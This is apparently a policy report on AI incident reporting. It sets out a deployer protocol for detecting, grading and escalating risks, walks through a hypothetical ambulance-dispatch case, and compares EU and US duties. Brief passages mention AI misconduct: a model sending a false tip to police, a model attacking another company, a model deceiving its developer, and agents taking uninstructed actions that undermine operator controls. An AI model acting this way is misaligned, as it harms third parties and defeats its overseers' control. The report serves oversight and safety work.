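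Where reporting worked, the company usually had a specific fact to disclose. A mine owner lists citations, and a drug company forwards a death without deciding whether the drug caused it. GM's staff had to recognise a safety defect before they could report it, and for years they did not. Reporting also improved when somebody checked it. Italian banks improved their reporting after inspections that led to action, while the FDA tolerated late reports and kept receiving them. Both patterns favour the published list of reportable events suggested earlier, backed by inspections.

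It is less certain that these effects would be the same size in AI. So few companies build frontier models that a study like the Italian one, with hundreds of banks, would be impossible. The laws in California, New York and Illinois also apply to largely the same developers, which leaves no obvious comparison group. Anonymity would also be harder. NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but if a report described an unreleased model attacking another company, most people in the industry could guess whose model it was.

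Excessive reporting is less likely to make regulators miss important warnings if only frontier developers must report, because there are few enough of them that one office could probably read every incident report, as the earlier workload estimates suggest. The problem would become serious if the duty extended to thousands of deployers.

AI systems also change faster than most regulated products. A drug keeps the same formula for decades, so reports about it accumulate until a pattern emerges. Developers replace their AI models every few months, and a fault in one version may disappear from the next or reappear in a different form. Unrecorded changes can make faults hard to trace. In 2006 a GM engineer approved a better ignition switch without giving it a new part number, and investigators later struggled to understand why older cars failed and newer ones did not. An AI incident report would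 therefore need to identify the exact version of the model and the safeguards in use at the time. The law would also need regular revision. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that policymakers be able to replace the measures used in a threshold, as well as update the numbers.

Causes are also harder to establish for AI incidents than for drug reactions. Drug regulators can compare how often a reaction occurs among people who take a medicine and people who do not. An AI incident may depend on the model, the deployer's instructions, the tools connected to it and what the user typed, and that combination may never occur again. This makes it harder to penalise a failure to report. A bank is penalised for not reporting a transaction when a court confirms that the money came from crime, but nobody may ever be able to confirm whether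 a model meant to deceive its developer.

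## How a deployer can find, grade and escalate a risk

Deployers usually learn about a problem in pieces, such as a complaint, an odd output, or an injury that may have nothing to do with the AI system. Staff then have to decide whether to switch the system off and whom to tell, often before anyone knows the cause. They will decide faster if the organisation has settled most of the procedure in advance. No official document gives deployers a complete procedure, but EU law, American government guidance and research on incident reports supply most of the parts. Together, these form a five-stage protocol of preparation, detection, grading, decision and review.

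### Before the system goes into use

A deployer can start by listing every AI system it uses, the reporting duties that apply to each, the deadlines and the recipients' contact details. Staff shouldn't have to look these up during an emergency, especially since one event can fall under several laws. Under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive, for example, organisations in sectors such as energy and water have 24 hours to report an incident that disrupts an essential service, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. If the same incident exposes personal data, the GDPR's 72-hour deadline applies as well.

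The list should also record whether the organisation is still only a deployer. Mills (2026) points out in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a deployer takes on the developer's duties if it puts its own brand on someone else's system, substantially modifies it, or repurposes it for a high-risk use. A council that turns a general chatbot into a tool for deciding who gets housing benefit could therefore have to file the developer's reports as well as its own.

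The organisation then names one person who decides whether to suspend a system and report a problem, and a deputy with the same authority. A committee takes too long to convene, and the deputy can act when the first person is asleep or on holiday. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends drills. A useful drill would be an unannounced call at 3 a.m. on a Sunday to test whether anyone answers and knows how to switch the system off.

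The last preparation is the contract with the developer. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile urges organisations to put AI-specific terms in their contracts and include key suppliers in incident planning, according to Farmer and Abutouq, two lawyers who have summarised it. For incident reporting, a deployer would want at least these terms:

- a contact at the developer who answers day and night
- notice of every update, with a version number
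- access to any logs the developer holds, and a promise to preserve them after an incident
- a prompt warning if another customer reports a similar fault
- confirmation that nothing in the contract stops the deployer from talking to a regulator

Without such terms, a deployer may struggle to find anyone to tell. Sidhu and colleagues surveyed the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and found that only six explicitly mentioned a channel for reporting problems. The other five may have channels that their frameworks leave out, but having to look for one during an emergency could delay the report.

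### Finding problems

Automated monitoring is necessary because nobody can read every output, but it misses many incidents. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, such as engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services, and monitors caught the rest.

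The researchers give two main explanations. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other kinds of software. Such a tool detects when a service stops responding but may miss one that responds promptly with nonsense, so users often reported those failures.

The human reports were also more reliable, as about 6.6% of them were false alarms, against 11.0% of the monitors' alerts. But engineers took longer to resolve the incidents that people reported, and more often had to pass them to a different team (14.3%, against 9.3%). Monitors attach details such as the name of the failing service, which a customer may not know. A deployer can get some of the same benefit by giving staff a short form that automatically fills in the time and the system's name and version.

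The 38.3% figure comes from one company and mostly concerns reliability. Only 14.5% of the severe incidents studied in depth involved invalid output. The rest involved slow performance or failed deployments. The 38.3% figure also covers only incidents that somebody noticed. It is good evidence that a deployer needs human reports, but it does not show what share of harmful outputs a hospital's or a bank's monitors would miss.

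Slow detection can delay disclosure more than slow reporting does. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, as Hoefer recounts. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A 24-hour reporting deadline would have saved only days, because most of the delay came before anyone at the company knew about the tip. Sidhu and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations set a target for the average time from an incident's start to its detection, and escalate when they miss it.

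More monitoring produces more alerts, and staff who see hundreds a day stop reading them. Sidhu and colleagues suggest merging duplicates and ranking alerts by priority, as long as the software never hides an alert in a high-severity category or a new type of anomaly. They also suggest recalibrating the monitors after every major change to the system, because an update may change what counts as normal.

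Staff should report near misses too, including those that look like a colleague's mistake. The British medical device guidance *Examples of incidents to report* describes a user who wrongly assembles a ventilated patient's breathing circuit, causing pressure to build up. The event is reportable even if the patient was unharmed, because it could have caused serious harm, and the report should address whether the device's design made the mistake easy to make. An AI system that presents doubtful answers confidently may likewise lead users into mistakes.

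### Grading severity and evidence

Each report then gets two grades, one for the worst harm that could plausibly result and one for the strength of the evidence that the AI system is involved. Grading the plausible harm, and not just the harm that occurred, keeps near misses from being given low priority, since a fault that only delays one patient's treatment may kill another patient.

| Worst plausible harm | One unexplained sign | A plausible link to the system | The system probably contributed |
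|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: an inconvenience that staff can put right | Log it | Log it and include it in a monthly summary to the developer | Tell the developer and ask for a fix |
| Serious: an injury needing hospital care, or a breach of someone's rights | Investigate the same day | Suspend the system; tell the developer and the authority the same day | Do the same, and warn the people affected |
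| Critical: a death, or serious harm to many people | Call the decision-maker within an hour; have staff check every output by hand | Suspend the system at once; tell the developer and the authority within hours | Do the same, and warn everyone who may be at risk |

A link is plausible if, for example, the system gave a wrong output shortly before the harm, or a fault began just after an update. The link becomes probable when the records show how the output led to the harm, or when similar cases occur more often than chance would explain.

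The bottom row calls for action on weaker evidence because, as in the threshold formula discussed earlier, a larger harm justifies disclosure at a lower probability. The middle column follows Article 26(5), which requires deployers to suspend and report a high-risk system if they suspect it presents a risk. The top row does not lead to suspension because the AI Act takes its meaning of "risk" from product safety law, where the danger must exceed what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. The table cannot override a legal duty, so the person grading a report should check the list of duties first.

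Threats by users need separate criteria, since reporting one means giving a person's name to the police.

### Deciding, containing and reporting

The decision-maker's first task is to write down when the problem began, when the first employee noticed it, when someone realised that the AI system might be involved, and when the decision-maker heard about it. Laws differ on which of these times the reporting deadline runs from, and people's memories of the order soon change. If in doubt, the organisation should count from the earliest time an employee knew of the problem.

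The deployer next contains the harm, which can conflict with preserving the evidence. Engineers like to undo a faulty update by restoring the previous version, which Chen and colleagues found was the remedy in 15.2% of the severe incidents. But this can erase the version that caused the harm, and the developer of a high-risk system has to tell the authorities before restoring the earlier one. A deployer can avoid the conflict by switching the system off, using a manual procedure instead, and copying the logs and the installed version before anyone repairs the system.

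The first notice should be short, because its purpose is to let others act. The European Commission's draft guidance lists early warning as one aim of reporting, and a notice that waits for a full explanation cannot provide it. Sidhu and colleagues offer a template that makes a quick report easier. The reporter marks each date and number as known, estimated or unknown, describes what the system did without explaining why, and lists suspected causes under a separate heading. The reporter also labels each report as initial, follow-up or final, and a shared number links the reports.

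Other published forms ask for different things. Sidhu and colleagues compared three:

- The European Commission's form concentrates on identifying the product, by its EU database number and software version, and leaves the definitive cause to the final report.
- The OECD's form asks more about how people were using the system, how much it did on its own, and which groups it affected.
- The form from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, asks for technical documents about the model and whether anyone can remedy the harm.

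A deployer can usually answer the first two from its own records, but the developer may be the only one with the documents for the third. The Commission's form has a different weakness, since its questions about who suffered harm focus on users. When a bank's software wrongly rejects a loan, the user is the bank employee and the person harmed is the applicant. Deployers should describe such people in the free text.

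The organisation should send the full report once it knows more. The report should correct any errors in the first notice, describe the sequence of events, identify the cause as far as possible, and state what has changed. Article 73 sets no deadline for a developer to complete a report that was first submitted incomplete, so the organisation should agree a date with the developer. Thirty days would be reasonable for most incidents.

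### Reviewing small events together

In a monthly review, staff group the minor events by system, version and type of error, and treat a cluster as one event with a higher grade. An organisation might move three similar near misses within 30 days up one row in the table. The number is arbitrary at first and should change with experience.

The review also tests the thresholds themselves. The threshold for investigating may be too low if staff investigated 40 reports in a month and none involved a real fault, and it is too high if a serious incident began with a sign that somebody logged and forgot. Sidhu and colleagues recommend recording both false alarms and missed incidents. Missed incidents are harder to record because the organisation has to look for them, for example by having an expert check a few dozen unflagged outputs each month.

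### An ambulance service after a bad update

Suppose a regional ambulance service in the EU uses an AI system to rank emergency calls by urgency, which the AI Act treats as a high-risk use. It is March 2028, the high-risk duties apply, and the developer first sold the system in January 2028. Assume that the software is not a medical device and that no other EU law gives the developer an equivalent reporting duty, since either condition would narrow what the developer must report under the Act.

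| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 6 March, 22:00 | The developer installs an update |
| Tuesday 7 March, 03:10 | The system gives a caller with chest pain a low rank; an ambulance arrives 48 minutes later and the patient dies |
| 04:15 | The dispatcher files a report saying that the rank looked wrong |
| 08:00 | The duty manager reads the report and calls the medical director, who is the named decision-maker |
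| 08:20 | The medical director suspends the system, and dispatchers start to rank calls by hand |
| 08:45 | Technicians copy the logs and the installed version |
| 09:30 | The service tells the developer, then the distributor and the market surveillance authority |
| 14:00 | A search of the night's calls finds four near misses; the service sends a follow-up notice |
| 16:00 | The developer sends its own first report to the authority |

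At 04:15 the service had one unexplained sign and a death. According to the grading table, somebody should have called the medical director within an hour. Instead the report waited nearly four hours for the morning shift, and two of the four near misses happened during that time.

By 08:00 the evidence was stronger, because the manager knew the developer had changed the system a few hours before the death. That made a link plausible, which is enough to suspend the system. On Tuesday morning nobody could rule out that the patient would have died even if an ambulance had come at once. But waiting for an answer would have meant trusting the system with every caller in the meantime.

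Suspending the system also carries a risk. Dispatchers working by hand may be slower, and on a busy night a slow ranking can also kill people. The service can suspend the system safely only if it has kept and practised a manual procedure, so it also needs to arrange this before use.

The first notice, sent at 09:30, might read:

> At 03:10 today your call-ranking system, version 4.2, gave a low rank to a caller with chest pain (call 1187). An ambulance arrived at 03:58 and the patient died. You updated the system at 22:00 yesterday. We do not know whether the update affected the rank or whether the rank contributed to the death. We are checking other calls. We suspended the system at 08:20 and have kept the logs and the installed version. Please confirm receipt and preserve your own records. We will write again by 14:00.

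The notice leaves out the patient's name, which the developer does not need, and does not guess at the cause. It also gives the time of the next message. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on best practices for service providers when communicating under pressure* (2026) says that good communication during an outage helps limit disruption and maintain credibility. Giving a time also saves the service from answering the same question repeatedly.

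Telling the developer first matters because other ambulance services may have installed the same update, and only the developer knows which ones. The developer can warn them before the authority has read the email.

The Commission's draft guidance would count the time from the dispatcher's report at 04:15, so the service would have until 04:15 on Wednesday to notify everyone. If the developer had not replied by 09:30 on Wednesday, 24 hours after the first notice, the service would have taken over the developer's duties to report and investigate.

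Because somebody died, the developer must report as soon as it suspects that its system was a cause, and no later than 17 March. Article 73's ten-day limit runs from when the developer or, "where applicable", the deployer became aware. The Act does not explain when the deployer's awareness counts. On a strict reading, a service that waited nine days to pass on the news could leave the developer one day to report, which is another reason for the contract to require prompt notice. After receiving the developer's report, the authority has seven days, until 14 March, to take appropriate measures, and it must notify the European Commission immediately.

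The four near misses were calls about chest pain or breathlessness that the system had ranked too low and dispatchers had moved up. To judge whether five such errors in one night are unusual, the service has to search earlier nights in the same way, because people find more errors when they look harder. Suppose the same search of the previous 30 nights finds three errors, or one every ten nights. The update then probably caused the increase, even though nobody has found the fault.

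The service also tells the dead patient's family what it knows. A doctor should do this before the press reports it. The AI Act's incident rules do not require the service to inform the family, although national laws on patient safety may.

Before the system goes back into use, the developer should find the cause, tell the authority about the repair in advance, and show that the new version ranks the five calls correctly. The new version also has to rank several thousand older calls well, because an engineer can fix five known cases without fixing the fault. For the first week, dispatchers could keep ranking calls by hand and compare their rankings with the system's. The review afterwards would change at least one rule, so that a staff report mentioning a death rings the decision-maker's phone at any hour.

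### Who decides, and who can object

The manager in charge of an AI product has reasons to see a warning sign as a minor fault. If the system is suspended, they may miss a deadline or lose a bonus, and they may have argued for buying it. General Motors treated the defect in its ignition switch as a minor fault. Product managers know the system best, so they should supply evidence, but somebody else should grade the risk and decide what to do.

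The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the four responsibilities that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models separates: risk ownership, support and monitoring, oversight, and assurance. The Code is written for developers, but a deployer can adapt this division. In the ambulance service, the head of dispatch would own the risk, the patient safety team would monitor it, the board would oversee both, and an internal auditor would check that the arrangement worked.

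Any employee should be able to raise a report's grade, but only the decision-maker should be able to lower it. The auditor should also regularly read a sample of the cases that the organisation chose not to report, because mistakes in those decisions are otherwise the least likely to be discovered.

Lawyers have their own conflict of interest, because a candid report can also help a plaintiff or a prosecutor, as Hoefer observes. They can reasonably ask staff to stick to the facts in a first notice, but they should not be able to delay the notice past the deadline.

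If the organisation still does not disclose the risk, an employee may want to report it externally. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), California's SB 53 protects only employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not retaliate against them for disclosing a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. An employee can ask a court to order an employer to stop retaliating. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel.

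These protections don't cover a frontier developer's sales staff or anyone who works for a deployer. A nurse in California who reported a dangerous AI system at her hospital would have to rely on the state's other laws for whistleblowers and health workers.

European law goes further, because the AI Act applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive to reports that a developer or deployer has breached the Act. Workers may report to an authority without first using an internal channel. They may go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time, or if the workers reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. If a worker is treated badly at work after making a report, the employer has to prove that the report was not the reason. Organisations with at least 50 workers generally need an internal channel, and must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three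 months.

The Directive protects reports of actual or reasonably suspected breaches, but not reports of danger as such. If the ambulance service had kept using the system after the death, the dispatcher could have told the authority and would probably have been protected, because the service had a duty to suspend its use. Someone who warned about a risk that involved no breach would have a weaker claim to protection.

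### What the law requires and what is good practice

Much of the protocol goes beyond the law, even for a high-risk system in the EU.

| Step | Required of a high-risk deployer under the AI Act? | What good practice adds |
|---|---|---|
| Name a decision-maker | Partly: competent people must oversee the system | A deputy, and drills |
| Agree a reporting route with the developer | No | Contract terms and a contact who always answers |
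| Monitor the system | Yes, following the developer's instructions | Staff and user reports |
| Record near misses | Not as such, but one may reveal a risk that is reportable | A log of all of them, with a monthly review |
| Grade reports | No | A written table |
| Suspend a risky system | Yes | A manual procedure that staff have practised |
| Keep logs | Yes, normally for at least six months if the deployer controls them | Copies that nobody can alter unnoticed |
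| Tell the developer and the authority | Yes | A short first notice within hours |
| Tell the people affected | Not under the incident rules | A prompt, factual explanation |

American guidance covers many of the same steps but is meant for different events. NIST, NSA and CISA set out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. They recommend severity scores and channels for outsiders to report problems, and they define a near miss as an event that presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of an incident. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents, though the agencies say they may also suit deployers. They count an event as a "control incident" only if an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. The ambulance software performed the task its operator gave it,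 but badly, so the death would not count as a control incident.

NIST's general guide to incident response does not fit the case either, because it deals with cybersecurity and nobody attacked the ambulance service. NIST staff were discussing possible changes to the guide in May 2026 (Nelson, 2026, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*). A companion presentation, *AI Incident Management: Sketching the Problem Space* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), shows that the work had only got as far as outlining the problem.

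The international standards body ISO publishes standards on managing AI, its risks and information security incidents. Sidhu and colleagues drew on several of them for their monitoring guidelines, including the advice to monitor riskier systems more closely. The standards can help an organisation build a procedure that an auditor can check, but they do not specify whether a particular death is reportable. CSET's researchers come closest to the protocol on near misses, which they would make compulsory to report whatever the severity.

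Outside the EU, a deployer may have almost no duty to follow these steps. A Californian ambulance service in the same situation would not have to report the death under SB 53. Unless the software counted as a medical device or another law applied, the developer might learn of the death only if its contract required the service to report it.
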